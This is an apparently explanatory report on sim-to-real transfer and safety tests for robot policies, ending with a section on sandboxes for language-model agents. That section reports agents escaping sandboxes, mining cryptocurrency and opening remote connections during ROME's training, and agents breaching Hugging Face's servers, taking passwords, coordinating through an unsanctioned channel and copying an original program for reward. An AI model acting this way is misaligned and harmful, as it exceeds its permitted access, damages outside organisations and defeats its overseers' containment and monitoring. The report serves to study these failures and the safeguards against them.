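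$$g(s, a) = \alpha\, f_{\text{sim}}^{-1}(s, f(s, a)) + (1 - \alpha)\, a$$

where α is a number between 0 and 1 that limits the correction, because errors in the two models can make the robot's motion jerky.

Suppose the policy commands a knee to bend by 10 degrees. The real knee lags and bends by only 6, while the simulated knee bends by the full 10. The first model predicts the 6-degree bend, and the second outputs the command that produces it in the simulator, which is also 6. With α at 0.9, the simulated knee receives a command of 6.4. The policy therefore trains with a knee that lags and learns to allow for it. On the real robot, the policy's commands go to the motors uncorrected.

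Hanna and Stone used this method to improve the walk of the NAO, a small humanoid robot. It walked 43 per cent faster than with one of the best hand-written programs. They chose the final policy by trying candidates on the real robot, so the method reduces risky trials without eliminating them. A new policy also takes the robot into new states, which the old recordings may not represent well, so engineers may have to collect more data and correct the simulator again.

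Errors can build up because one model's output feeds into the other. *Reinforced Grounded Action Transformation for Sim-to-Real Transfer* (2020) replaces the two models with a single one, trained by reinforcement learning to make simulated motion match real motion. The original method also predicts a single result for each command, but on uneven ground the same command might bend the knee by 3 degrees on one step and 9 on the next. The policy therefore never practises with this variation. The *SGAT poster* presents a version that includes this randomness. With it, a NAO robot learned to walk over uneven ground even though the simulated ground was flat.

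### Mixing real and simulated trials

Engineers can also train on real and simulated data together. *Physical AI* describes a study of pushing tasks in which adding simulated data raised success two- to sevenfold when real data were scarce. The gains levelled off unless the amount of real data grew too. Mixing real and simulated data throughout training worked better than training on simulated data first and real data afterwards.

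Simply mixing simulated and real trials can pull a policy towards behaviour that works only in the simulator. *A Multi-Fidelity Control Variate Approach for Policy Gradient Estimation* (Liu, Neary and colleagues, 2025, *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*) presents a method that avoids this, called multi-fidelity policy gradients. It builds on a family of algorithms that use a batch of trials to estimate how to change the policy. When there are few real trials, luck has a large effect on the estimate. The method uses simulated trials only to reduce that effect.

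Let X_h be the quantity computed from a real trial and X_l the same quantity from a matched simulated trial. The method replaces X_h with

$$Z = X_h + c\,(X_l - \mu_l)$$

where μ_l is the average of X_l over a large number of simulated trials and c is a constant. Since X_l − μ_l averages zero, Z has the same average as X_h, however bad the simulator is. With the best choice of c, the variance becomes

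$$\text{Var}(Z) = (1 - \rho^2)\,\text{Var}(X_h)$$

where ρ is the correlation between the real and simulated values. A correlation of 0.9 removes 81 per cent of the variance, and a correlation of 0.5 removes 25 per cent.

Suppose a real trial gives 12 and its simulated partner gives 30, while the simulator's average is 26. The simulated trial was 4 above average, so the real one was probably above average too. With c at −0.5, the method lowers the real result from 12 to 10. The method works even though the simulator's numbers are more than twice as large as the real ones.

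The simulated and real trials need to share some of their randomness, so Liu and colleagues start both in the same state and reuse the random numbers that the policy used to choose its actions in the real trial. This requires a simulator that can start from any chosen state. They proved that the method converges to a policy that is locally optimal in the real environment, meaning that, to a first approximation, no small change would improve it. The proof relies on standard assumptions and requires that the correlation between the two trials never fall to zero.

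Their experiments took place entirely in simulation, where a version of each task with altered gravity or friction stood in for the real world. Every policy update used 100 "real" steps and up to 100 times as many simulated ones. On a one-legged hopper and a two-legged walker, with gravity or friction between half and twice the normal value, the method beat training on real data alone in all eight cases. None of the three alternatives did so consistently, although some scored higher in some cases by relying more on the simulator.

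On a third task, a running robot called HalfCheetah, simulated data tended to hurt performance. Policies trained only in the simulator did significantly worse than those trained on the small amount of real data, and so did one of the two other methods for combining the data. The second did best on this task when friction changed moderately, but it needed separate tuning for each task. Multi-fidelity policy gradients did about as well as real data alone. At five times the normal friction, the alternatives all failed badly. The new method learned well for much of the run, but became unstable and finished with a lower score. Its typical final score fell below half of that for real data alone in only one of 15 settings, compared with five for training purely in the simulator.

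In one test, the simulator's reward was the exact opposite of the real one. An agent trained only in this simulator learned to end each attempt as quickly as possible. The new method did much better than both that agent and one trained on real data alone. It could use the same correction with the sign of c reversed, because an unusually low score in a simulated trial now indicated good luck in the corresponding real trial.

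This does not fix a missing penalty, because the reward in the real trials must still be correct. The real trials also bring back the hazards of learning in the real world, since the policy explores throughout training. Training ran for up to a million "real" steps, which would take a robot that acts 50 times a second about five and a half hours. With more than about 500 real steps per update, the method had little advantage over real data alone. It is therefore most useful where real trials are expensive but their risks are tolerable. Liu and colleagues leave tests on real robots to future work.

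### Changing the hardware

An engineer can also leave the simulator and the policy unchanged and make the robot more tolerant of errors. In *Sim-to-real transfer for manipulation with zero-shot embodiment augmentation* (*Frontiers in Robotics and AI*, September 2026), Hughes tested this on picking up objects. The policy trained with a rigid gripper in a randomised simulator, then ran on a real robot with either a rigid gripper or a compliant one, which gives way when it presses against something.

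When Hughes raised the table by 6 mm, the results were:

| Gripper | Trials with a lift | Trials with a safety stop |
|---|---|---|
| Rigid | 36.7% | 53.3% |
| Compliant | 63.3% | 16.7% |

A simple spring shows why a few millimetres matter. If the fingers try to go 6 mm below the surface of the table, they press on it with a force of

$$F = kx$$

where k is the stiffness and x is the distance. With a stiffness of 50 newtons per millimetre, the force is 300 newtons, about the weight of a 30 kg child. With a stiffness of 1, it is 6 newtons.

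The policy had trained with a rigid gripper, so switching to a compliant one made the simulator less accurate, but the robot performed better. The percentages are consistent with 30 trials per gripper, which would make the difference 8 lifts and 11 safety stops. This evidence is encouraging but modest, and the compliant gripper still failed to lift the object in more than a third of trials. Compliance also generally improved performance and safety in the other tests, which used different disturbances and unfamiliar objects. It can soften a collision with a table that is slightly too high, but it will not help a robot that reaches for the wrong object.

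### Simulation or real data

Robotics researchers disagree about which kind of experience should be the foundation of robot learning. In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, Vedder argues for simulation. He expects robots to follow the path of language models, which first imitate large amounts of data and then improve by reinforcement learning. He argues that imitation alone leaves robots unreliable and that people cannot keep correcting them on every new task. He is confident that the winning approach will be to rebuild real tasks in traditional simulators and have robots practise there. World Labs, which has a commercial interest in the question, holds a similar view.

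Physical Intelligence has not declared itself against simulation, but in practice its robots improved at making espresso and folding laundry through real attempts and human corrections. *Position* argues for learning after deployment, which also favours real data. Vedder himself says robotics labs are mostly trying to scale up imitation learning, despite a shortage of data. He and Xu note that one well-known Google project needed 13 robots and 17 months to collect about 130,000 demonstrations.

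Aljalbout and colleagues say it is unclear whether simulation will remain a major tool in robotics, but they believe it has untapped potential.

The evidence for training in simulation is strongest for tasks with rigid objects. He and Xu describe a grasping system that trained in simulation and succeeded in 70 per cent of real attempts. After practice on 5,000 real grasps, it reached 91 per cent, about as good as the earlier system that had learned from 580,000 real grasps.

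Training on real data seems to have an advantage for soft materials. A policy trained in simulation in 2018 succeeded about 90 per cent of the time on the easiest of its cloth tasks, but only about 40 per cent of the time on diagonal folding. Physical Intelligence's robots succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time on T-shirts and shorts after practising with real ones. The projects are seven years apart and the tasks differ, so the results are not directly comparable, but He and Xu also find that the gap between simulation and reality is widest for cloth, rope and other soft objects. They warn that, across the wider literature, only 15 of the 185 papers whose claims they graded both isolated the effect of what was transferred and reported how much the results varied, and they found no independent replications.

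The best mixture of simulated and real data therefore depends on the task and on the mistakes a robot would have to make to collect the real data. A lab can easily collect 5,000 failed grasps of a plastic block, but nobody should collect collisions with patients, so a hospital robot has to learn about those in simulation. However, Aljalbout and colleagues point out that simulated people usually follow preset movements and react in only basic ways.

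## Safety guarantees and tests before a simulator-trained policy is deployed

A hospital that buys a cleaning robot needs to know, before the robot's first shift, whether it will stay within its safety limits. A high success rate does not show this. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), a survey of robots that handle objects, points out that a policy can place objects as accurately on a real robot as in simulation and still exceed its force limits. The policy can also keep avoiding collisions while losing the margin it needs to recover from a mistake.

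During training, developers can make the policy cautious wherever the simulator might be wrong. They can also test the finished policy against recordings from the real world before it acts there.

### Raising the cost where simulators disagree

SPiDR, which As and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025, builds on domain randomisation by making training pessimistic. With a cost limit, domain randomisation keeps the average cost across the varied simulators within the limit, but the real-world cost can be higher than that average.

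A policy can meet its safety limit in simulation and break it in reality even if every simulator is nearly right. In a simplified version of an example by As and colleagues, a robot chooses between two routes, and at most 55 per cent of runs may end in an accident. In simulation, the quick route ends in an accident in 55 per cent of runs and the slow one in 50 per cent. In reality, both figures are 5 points higher. Training picks the quick route because it earns more reward and just meets the limit in simulation, but in reality it has accidents in 60 per cent of runs. The slow route would have met the limit in both simulation and reality. Adding more simulators doesn't help if they all make the same 5-point error.

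As and colleagues proved a bound on how far the real cost can exceed the simulated one:

$$C_{\text{real}}(\pi) \le \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\left[\,C_{\xi}(\pi) + \frac{\gamma L}{1-\gamma}\,W_{\xi}(\pi)\right]$$

Here ξ is one set of simulator settings, and C_ξ is the policy's expected cost under those settings. W_ξ is the average distance between the simulator's predicted next state and the real one, over the states and actions the policy visits in that simulator. The proof uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the predicted outcomes would have to shift to match the real ones. L is the most the expected future cost can change per unit of distance between two states.

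W is a distance, so it stays small when the simulator's error is small, unlike the error term in the standard simulation lemma. Suppose γ is 0.99, the simulator is off by an average of 1 mm per step, and L is 10 per metre, meaning that moving the robot by a metre changes its future cost by at most 10. The real cost can then exceed the simulated cost by at most 0.99. But L has to hold everywhere, so one staircase where a centimetre separates a future cost of 0 from a future cost of 100 raises L to 10,000 per metre and the possible excess to 990, which makes the bound useless.

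Nobody can calculate W without data from the real robot. SPiDR therefore replaces it with something the simulators can supply, which is how much they disagree with each other:

1. The program draws many sets of settings and runs a copy of the robot under each.
2. At each step, it also sends the copy's current state and action to n further simulators with other settings, and each predicts the next state.
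3. It calculates the variance of those predictions for each number that describes the state, adds the variances up to get v, and raises the cost of the step from c to c + κv, where κ is a fixed weight.
4. An ordinary algorithm for constrained problems then trains the policy on the raised costs, with the cost limit unchanged.

Suppose the cleaning robot brakes on carpet and four simulators all predict that it will slide 0.1 metres. The variance is zero, so the cost doesn't change. On a polished floor they predict 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5 metres, and the variance is 0.025. With κ = 20, this adds 0.5 to the cost of that step. The policy can still brake hard on a polished floor, but doing so uses up more of the cost limit, so training favours slowing down earlier.

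If the penalty is at least as large as the true error term in every state, any policy that keeps its cost plus the penalty within the limit is also safe in the real world. On three simulated tasks, eight simulators were enough to stay within the limit, and using up to 32 made training only slightly longer.

### Tests on a car and a four-legged robot

As and colleagues trained policies entirely in simulation and ran them on two real machines. A remote-controlled race car had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles or leaving its arena, and was tested in five trials. The Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot, had to follow commands to walk and turn, and was tested in ten trials for each policy. The Go1 incurred a cost of 1 at every step in which any joint entered the outer quarter of its range, because extreme joint angles can make the legs hit each other and cause a fall or damage.

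On both the car and the Go1, SPiDR met the cost limit in simulation and in reality, while ordinary domain randomisation met it in simulation but exceeded it by a wide margin in reality. The SPiDR car also earned more reward, because the other car drove too fast and often overshot the goal. On the Go1, both methods lost about the same amount of reward when moved from simulation to the real robot. RAMU, which trains for pessimistic outcomes in a single simulator, followed the commands in only about 12 per cent of trials and fell in the rest, while SPiDR never fell. RAMU ran with its default settings and without domain randomisation, so it may have been a weak baseline.

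Simpler kinds of caution did not work on the car. When As and colleagues lowered the cost limit in simulation, the real cost fell but stayed too high. Even a simulated limit of zero failed, because the training algorithm couldn't find a policy that met it. A lower limit also requires the same extra caution everywhere, even where the simulators are accurate. In a separate simulated test, they quadrupled the range of throttle settings, and the policy trained with domain randomisation still exceeded the cost limit.

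These are good results for a method that is easy to add to existing training code, but they come from few trials. If a policy completes ten runs without falling, its true fall rate could still be as high as about a quarter, at 95 per cent confidence.

The results also depend on κ, and choosing κ took some real-world testing. As and colleagues recommend starting with a value that makes the penalty about as large as the largest ordinary cost. The engineer then tries smaller values on the real robot until its cost comes close to the limit. If the starting value is large enough, the first deployment is safe, and the later trials are needed only to improve performance. But in those trials, the engineer discovers that κ is too small by seeing the robot exceed the limit.

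### When all the simulators are wrong together

SPiDR's penalty does not account for a hazard that every simulator leaves out. If no version of the simulated hospital contains a glass door, every version predicts that the robot will roll straight on. The variance between the predictions is zero, so SPiDR adds no penalty and the real robot drives into the glass.

The proof's assumptions exclude this case. The real dynamics must be close to the mixture of all the simulators, and the simulators' predictions must differ by at least c₃ in every state. The value of κ needed for the proof contains the factor 2/c₃, which grows without limit as the simulators approach complete agreement. According to As and colleagues, a minimum spread is reasonable because real machines and sensors are noisy. Noise in a simulator does add to the variance, but it spreads the predictions around a path through the doorway,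 and none of them includes the glass.

SPiDR nevertheless did well in tests where all the training simulators left out the same thing. In one test, they all used a simplified car model that ignored the forces between tyres and ground. The test simulator included those forces and a detailed model of the motor, and SPiDR was the only one of four methods to stay within the limit. In five other simulated tasks, the test environment varied a property, such as friction, mass or torso length, that had been fixed during training. SPiDR met the limit on all five, while ordinary domain randomisation met it on none.

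The likely explanation is that simulators differing in one setting often disagree in situations where other errors matter too. When As and colleagues mapped the disagreement for a cart that swings up a pole, it increased with the force of the action and peaked when the pole was nearly upright, where a tiny push decides which way it falls. Similarly, car simulators that differ only in throttle response will disagree most at high speed, where leaving out tyre forces also does the most harm. A policy that avoids situations where simulators disagree gets some protection against errors nobody anticipated, but none against a glass door in a quiet corridor, where the motion is slow and the simulators all agree.

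Testing a finished policy in a simulator also misses hazards that the simulator leaves out. In *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (2026), the researchers allowed a policy onto a real cart-and-pole or quadrotor only if it had a mathematical certificate or had passed a statistical check. They trained each policy on increasingly hard starting conditions and measured its safe operating region, the set of conditions it could handle. For the quadrotor, this region was 224 times as large as with methods from control theory. Policies with a large region transferred better than policies from an early stage of the same training, so the size of the region is a useful sign of readiness. But statistical checks in a simulator can only bound the chance of failure there. For example, 3,000 simulated runs without a failure would put that chance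 below 0.1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, but this bound would not cover a hospital's glass door if the simulator didn't include one.

### Judging a new policy from the old one's recordings

Recordings from the real hospital include the glass door. If a baseline policy already works there safely, its recordings can provide evidence about a candidate policy that has never run there. This is called off-policy evaluation, and Tangri and Calliess based Dejavu, a deployment test published in November 2026, on it.

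The method gives more weight to recordings of choices that the candidate would make more often than the baseline policy does. Suppose the baseline takes a wide route on 80 per cent of trips, at an average cost of 5, and a direct route on 20 per cent, at an average cost of 30. Its expected cost is 10. The candidate would take each route half the time. Each recording of the direct route gets a weight of 0.5/0.2, or 2.5, and each recording of the wide route gets 0.5/0.8, or 0.625. The weighted average is 0.2 × 2.5 × 30 + 0.8 × 0.625 × 5 = 17.5, which is the candidate's true expected cost. With a cost limit of 15, the hospital could reject the candidate without running it.

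When a policy makes many decisions in a row, the weights multiply. The estimate from one recorded episode is

$$X = \sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t \left(\prod_{i=0}^{t} \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_i \mid s_i)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_i \mid s_i)}\right) c_t$$

where π_new and π_old are the probabilities that the candidate and the baseline give to the recorded action aᵢ in state sᵢ. The dynamics do not appear in this formula. A floor responds to a given movement in the same way whichever policy chose it, so the probabilities of the floor's response cancel out. The test therefore needs no model of the hospital, and an inaccurate simulator cannot make it unsafe. The baseline does need to choose its actions partly at random, because recordings contain no evidence about an action that it never takes.

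### Why the candidate must stay close to the baseline

Multiplying the weights can make the estimate unreliable in long episodes. If the candidate is 1.1 times as likely as the baseline to take each recorded action, the weight after 100 steps is 1.1^100, or about 13,800. If it is 0.9 times as likely, the weight is about 0.00003. A few recordings can therefore determine the estimate even when the two policies differ only slightly.

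Over all possible recordings, the weights average 1, so a weight of 13,800 can occur in at most one in 13,800 of them. If the candidate's accidents happen mainly in episodes with such large weights, a hospital with 1,000 recordings will probably have no such episodes, and the candidate will look much safer than it is.

Tangri and Calliess deal with this in two ways. They start training the candidate in simulation from the baseline policy and subtract from the reward a penalty that grows with the KL divergence between the candidate and the baseline, so the candidate changes only a little at a time. They also cap the accumulated weight at about 2.7. If the ratio were 1.1 at every step, an episode would reach the cap at its 11th step. In practice, ratios above and below 1 partly cancel, so most episodes take longer to reach the cap or never do.

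The cap on the weights keeps any single recording from dominating the estimate, but it can only lower the estimated cost, so it can make a policy look safer than it is. The safety proof assumes that no weight ever reaches the cap. If that were true, the average weight after capping would be exactly 1. It was 0.80, 0.92 and 0.98 in the three experiments, so the assumption did not strictly hold in any of them. In the worst case, if the average were 0.80 at every step, the bound would allow the true cost to exceed the estimate by up to 20, when the cost limit was only 5. The evidence that this did not happen comes from separate runs of the deployed policies, not from the proof.

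### Betting against the cost limit

If a few dozen episodes give an estimate of 12, the true cost could still be 15 or more. Dejavu therefore also calculates an upper bound that allows for chance, using an imaginary series of bets.

The program first divides each episode's weighted cost X by the largest value it could have, which gives a number Y between 0 and 1. It divides the cost limit by the same amount to get a threshold m. A gambler then starts with a capital of 1 and bets, episode by episode, that Y will be below m:

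$$K_n = K_{n-1}\,\bigl(1 + b_n\,(m - Y_n)\bigr)$$

Kₙ is the capital after n episodes and bₙ is the size of the bet, which the program must fix before it looks at Yₙ. If the candidate's true average is at or above m, the bets do not increase the capital on average, however the program sizes them. Ville's inequality, a theorem from 1939, then limits the probability that the capital ever reaches 1/α to at most α. Dejavu deploys the candidate if the capital reaches 1/α, so the probability of deploying a candidate whose true average is at or above m is at most α.

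For example, suppose m is 0.2, every bet is 0.5 and α is 5 per cent, so the capital has to reach 20 to pass. An episode with Y = 0.1 multiplies the capital by 1.05, and 62 of these in a row are enough. An episode with Y = 0.7 multiplies it by 0.75, and recovering that loss takes six episodes with Y = 0.1.

The word "ever" in the theorem means that the betting test's guarantee covers all checks together, so an engineer can check whenever new recordings arrive and stop as soon as the capital is high enough. With an ordinary statistical test, an engineer who checks after every batch of data and stops at the first good result will pass unsafe policies too often, because each check is another chance for an unsafe policy to pass by luck.

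The engineer must not train or choose a candidate policy using the recordings that will be used to test it. Otherwise, training could produce a policy that works well only on those recordings, just as it can produce one that exploits errors in a simulator.

### A shrinking budget for errors

A robot that keeps improving will need repeated tests. If each test has a 5 per cent chance of passing an unsafe policy, errors become likely after a few dozen tests. Tangri and Calliess therefore limit the total probability of passing an unsafe policy over the robot's lifetime and divide it among the tests. In the simplest schedule, test k gets a share of 1/(k(k + 1)), so the shares are 1/2, 1/6, 1/12, 1/20 and so on. The shares never add up to more than 1, however many tests there are. With a total of 7.5 per cent, the first test is allowed a 3.75 per cent chance of passing an unsafe policy, the second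 1.25 per cent and the third 0.625 per cent.

Later tests have to be stricter, but the number of recordings they require grows only with the logarithm of 1/α. By the tenth test, the share is 1/110, and the test requires a little more than twice as many recordings as the first.

Dejavu improves on this schedule by passing on unused shares. If a candidate passes and is safe, no error has occurred, so the next test gets that test's share as well as its own. After a long run of successes, the level for each test settles at about 65 per cent of the total instead of shrinking towards zero. When a candidate fails, Dejavu reuses its recordings to judge the next candidate. To keep the guarantee valid, it fixes the levels for all possible retries before collecting any of those recordings.

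Dejavu guarantees that, with a probability of at least 1 minus the total allowed error probability, no policy it ever deploys breaks the cost limit. The initial baseline needs its own check, for which Tangri and Calliess set aside another 2.5 per cent.

### How the methods compared

They compared Dejavu with three alternatives on three tasks, with 20 training runs for each. In HalfCheetahVelocity, a two-legged runner tries to go fast but incurs a cost above 3.21 metres per second. In PointGoal, a robot drives to a goal among 16 hazards. In IcyLake, a character crosses a small grid with icy squares. Each task had a training simulator and a "production" environment, a second simulator with different settings that stood in for the real world. For example, the runner's motors were 10 to 30 per cent stronger in production, and the PointGoal robot's commands took effect one step late. The training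 simulators were deliberately set up to underestimate cost.

The three alternatives were SPiDR; CPO, which learned directly in production; and high-confidence policy improvement (HCPI), a 2015 method that also tests candidates on data recorded from the baseline. HCPI fixes the amount of data for each test in advance, and its error guarantee applies to each test separately.

| Method | Where the candidate learns | Test before deployment | Safety in production | Reward | Production steps per run, HalfCheetahVelocity |
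|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | Production | None | Often over the limit | Highest | 10 million |
| SPiDR | Simulator | None | Safe | Below Dejavu | 0 |
| HCPI | Production recordings | Fixed amount of data | Safe | Barely improved | 9.9 million |
| Dejavu | Simulator | Betting test | Safe | Highest of the safe methods | 9.6 million |

The results support Dejavu, but much of the difference between it and HCPI may come from better candidates rather than a better test. HCPI had to make each candidate with one small CPO update from 64 production episodes, while Dejavu trained each of its candidates for 4.1 million simulated steps.

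The zero for SPiDR does not count the runs that Tangri and Calliess used to choose κ. They tried several values on each task, with three production runs per value, and favoured values that kept SPiDR safe. On IcyLake, the recommended starting value was so large that no policy could meet the limit on the raised cost, so training would only have cut cost without pursuing reward. Dejavu did not need tuning for each task, but it does need recordings from a baseline policy, so a company without such a policy cannot use it. SPiDR needs only a simulator and a good guess for κ.

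### The price of a guarantee

Dejavu's main drawback is the amount of data it needs. Tangri and Calliess proved that the expected number of episodes needed to pass a candidate is at least roughly

$$2 \ln\!\left(\frac{1}{\alpha}\right) \frac{R - d}{d - C}$$

where d is the cost limit, C is the candidate's true cost and R is the largest weighted cost that an episode could have. In HalfCheetahVelocity, d is 5 and R is about 272, because the test has to allow for an episode in which everything goes wrong at the highest weight. The first test has an α of about 1.9 per cent, since Dejavu keeps part of the first share for retries. A candidate with a true cost of 4 would then need at least 2,100 episodes on average, about twice the 1,024 that the experiment allowed per test. One with a true cost of 2 would need at least 700. The test is thus likely to reject many safe policies that run close to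 the limit.

A robot that acts 50 times a second would need a little over two days of continuous operation to record 9.6 million steps. A fleet of cleaning robots could easily record that many, particularly as the recordings come from ordinary work by a policy that is already safe, but a single surgical robot could take years.

The proof also assumes that episodes are independent, start from the same mix of situations and follow the same dynamics. On a ward, a spill that the robot spreads in the morning is still there in the afternoon, so its rounds aren't independent. If the hospital changes its floor polish, recordings from the old floor no longer support the guarantee. Tangri and Calliess leave continuous operation and changing dynamics to future work.

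SPiDR and Dejavu both limit the expected cost, so a policy that is harmless on most days and disastrous on a few can satisfy either one. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers limits on the probability that a whole run is unsafe. It extends a training method that, with high probability, keeps to its constraints throughout learning. The resulting policies went from simulation to humanoid and flying robots with no further training. A hospital could use such a method to propose candidate policies and still test each one on its own recordings.

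### Judging treatments from patient records

Hospital records also contain data from a baseline policy, the treatment decisions of doctors. The same weighting can estimate from these records how well a computer's treatment policy would perform, without testing it on patients, but the estimate can be badly wrong.

Consider an invented example with 1,000 patients who have the same blood pressure on record. Half of them look very ill to the doctors, but nobody writes that down. The doctors give a high dose of a drug to 80 per cent of the patients who look very ill and to 20 per cent of the others. The deaths are:

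| Patients | Low dose | High dose |
|---|---|---|
| Look very ill | 40 of 100 | 120 of 400 |
| Do not | 40 of 400 | 5 of 100 |
| All | 80 of 500 (16%) | 125 of 500 (25%) |

The high dose saves lives in both groups, but it looks worse overall because the sickest patients usually get it. Suppose a candidate policy would give everyone with this blood pressure the low dose. The records show that doctors chose the low dose half the time, so each low-dose patient gets a weight of 2 and each high-dose patient a weight of 0. The estimated death rate is 16 per cent, which looks better than the 20.5 per cent under the doctors. The true rate would be 25 per cent, because 40 per cent of the very ill patients and 10 per cent of the others would die. Giving everyone the high dose would lower the death rate to 17.5 per cent.

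With more records, the confidence bound would approach 16 per cent, and the hospital would become more confident in a wrong figure. The weights are wrong because the doctors' choices depended on something missing from the records. Dejavu avoids this problem when its baseline is a program that acts only on recorded observations, because the engineer can then look up the exact probability of each action. The problem would return if a nurse sometimes steered the robot by hand and nobody recorded why.

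In long treatments, the weights multiply with each decision. If a candidate policy and the doctors would agree on each decision half the time, only about one patient in 1,024 gets the candidate's choice for ten decisions in a row. A set of 5,000 records would contain about five such patients, and the whole estimate would depend on them. Even if the true death rate were 20 per cent, there would be about a one-in-three chance that all five survived, making the estimated death rate zero.

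### Adapting to a new place

If a candidate policy fails a test, the hospital still has no better policy. Someone then has to train another candidate or let the robot learn on site. Wendl and colleagues chose on-site learning with SOOPER, which relies on a cautious fallback policy while it learns.

*Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety* (2026) studies how much data a learner needs when it practises on a family of related tasks and then adapts to a new one while staying within a cost limit. The paper gives an algorithm with a guarantee on how many samples it needs to find a nearly optimal policy that meets the limit. It also proves a matching lower bound by constructing hard cases in which no algorithm could succeed with substantially less data. Practice on similar hospital wards could therefore shorten a robot's learning on a new one, but only to a point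 that depends on how hard the new ward is. In grid-world tests with unfamiliar tasks, the method explored safely and learned more efficiently than the alternatives.

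## Sandboxes for language-model agents and their breaches

A hospital cleaning robot can make even its worst mistakes safely in a simulator because they can't affect patients there. Language-model agents, which act through tools such as a terminal or a browser, usually learn by trial and error on real computers running real software. Developers try to prevent harm by training them in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep an agent's actions from affecting anything outside it. In several recent cases, agents' actions affected outside systems anyway.

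### How an agent trains in software

*Let It Flow* (2025) describes how developers trained ROME, an open-source agent for programming and other computer work. Each training task combines a written instruction, a recipe for setting up a computer with the right files and programs, and a set of automatic tests. One task might ask the agent to fix a program that adds up invoices wrongly. Training then repeats four steps:

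1. A control program starts a fresh sandbox and gives the agent the task.
2. The agent writes a command, such as one that opens a file. The sandbox runs the command and returns the output, and the agent uses that output to choose its next command. This can go on for many turns.
3. When the attempt ends, the program runs the tests and turns the result into a reward, such as 1 if the invoices add up and 0 if they do not.
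4. The learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that commands from successful attempts become more likely.

The language model is the policy, each command is an action, and its output is an observation. The tests serve as the reward function and, like other reward functions, can leave things out. An agent that fakes a correct total may receive as much reward as one that repairs the program. ROME's developers therefore screened their tasks and tests with simple rules, a second language model, trial runs and spot checks by experts. Their system can run tens of thousands of sandboxes at once, and ROME trained on more than a million recorded attempts.

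An agent's mistakes in a physics simulator only change numbers in a program, but a language-model agent in a sandbox runs real commands, even if parts of its environment are imitations, such as a made-up online shop. A command that deletes files really deletes them, which is harmless only because nobody needs those files. A command that contacts another company's server will reach that server if the network lets it through. A leaky sandbox can therefore cause harm during training, whereas an inaccurate simulator mostly causes it after deployment.

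Even a very small chance of a leak matters when there are so many attempts. If one attempt in a million gets out of the sandbox, a training run of a million attempts has a 63 per cent chance of at least one escape. A safe environment therefore needs several safeguards:

- **Isolation.** Each attempt gets its own virtual computer, so an agent that wrecks its files wrecks nobody else's.
- **Restricted network access.** The sandbox blocks every outside connection that the task does not need.
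- **Minimal permissions.** The agent holds only the passwords and rights that its task requires. If thousands of sandboxes share one password, any of them can misuse it.
- **Monitoring that the agent cannot alter.** Logs and alarms run outside the sandbox, where the agent cannot edit them or switch them off.
- **A rule for stopping.** The developers decide beforehand which alarms end a run and who has the authority to end it.

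### Cryptocurrency mining during ROME's training

A firewall at Alibaba Cloud flagged suspicious traffic from the servers used to train the agent ROME. Some of the traffic probed the internal network, and some looked like cryptocurrency mining. The developers first suspected a configuration error or an outside attacker, but the alarms recurred at irregular intervals across several runs. They compared the times of the alarms with their training records and found that the traffic consistently coincided with attempts in which the agent was running code. They also found in the logs that the agent had started the steps that led to the traffic, without being told to in any task.

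*Let It Flow* describes an agent that opened a connection to an outside machine, which could have given someone there remote access. The agent also used graphics processors meant for training to mine cryptocurrency. The paper attributes both actions to reinforcement learning, as side effects of the agent using its tools freely in pursuit of reward.

A malicious software package might also explain these events. Programming agents often install packages, and one could have contained hidden mining software. The alarms would still coincide with attempts in which the agent ran code, and the logs would still show the agent starting the process. A remote connection is also more useful to an outside attacker than to an agent already running on the server. Repeating the suspicious attempts with only verified packages would help distinguish the two explanations.

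Under either explanation, the sandbox failed to block the traffic, and a firewall that the agent did not control caught it. In response, the developers built tasks with hidden security traps and example solutions that avoid them, and used both in later training. This training may make an agent behave better, but it does not make the sandbox block such traffic.

### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their agents had broken into other organisations' systems. The incidents happened during evaluations, which test a model without changing it, rather than during training. Both companies were testing how well their models could hack, so they ran them without some of the safeguards used in their public products.

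OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. The models had been working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking exercises. Their sandboxes had no direct internet access, but they could fetch software packages through a service inside OpenAI's network. The models exploited previously unknown flaws in that service to reach the internet, where they looked for the answers to the exercises.

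METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, investigated the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used an unsanctioned channel between 7 and 13 July. According to The Decoder, Hugging Face counted roughly 17,600 automated actions in the attack over two and a half days.

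According to OpenAI's August technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained passwords and limited internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also used accounts on four other services. Hugging Face reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it found no tampering with its public models or datasets.

Hugging Face itself detected the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July, before anyone knew whose agents were responsible. On 19 July, OpenAI received an alarm about activity in its own network, and the next day it linked that activity to the intrusion.

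The same kind of behaviour had already appeared in training. In May, an agent in a reinforcement learning run could not get a file it needed for its task, so it left a note in the package service asking other agents for it. Other agents began leaving notes too, and by 26 May some agents had reached the internet without permission. One team at OpenAI noticed some of this at the time, but the leaders who handled incidents did not learn how significant it was. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm that staff traced to an ExploitGym run, and the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. The monitoring had worked, but the company had no rule requiring a run to stop after such an alarm.

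Training may also have encouraged the behaviour. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It found a way to copy the original instead and was rewarded for it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that this sort of probing became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model in the breach. Similar exploits in OpenAI's earlier hide-and-seek experiment stayed inside the simulation, but these agents could reach real networks.

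Impossible tasks seem to have worsened the behaviour. The 898 exercises included 198 (22 per cent) that no model had ever solved, yet these made up 93 per cent of the exercises that the agents discussed on their channel. The figures do not show how much of the behaviour came from training and how much from the exercises.

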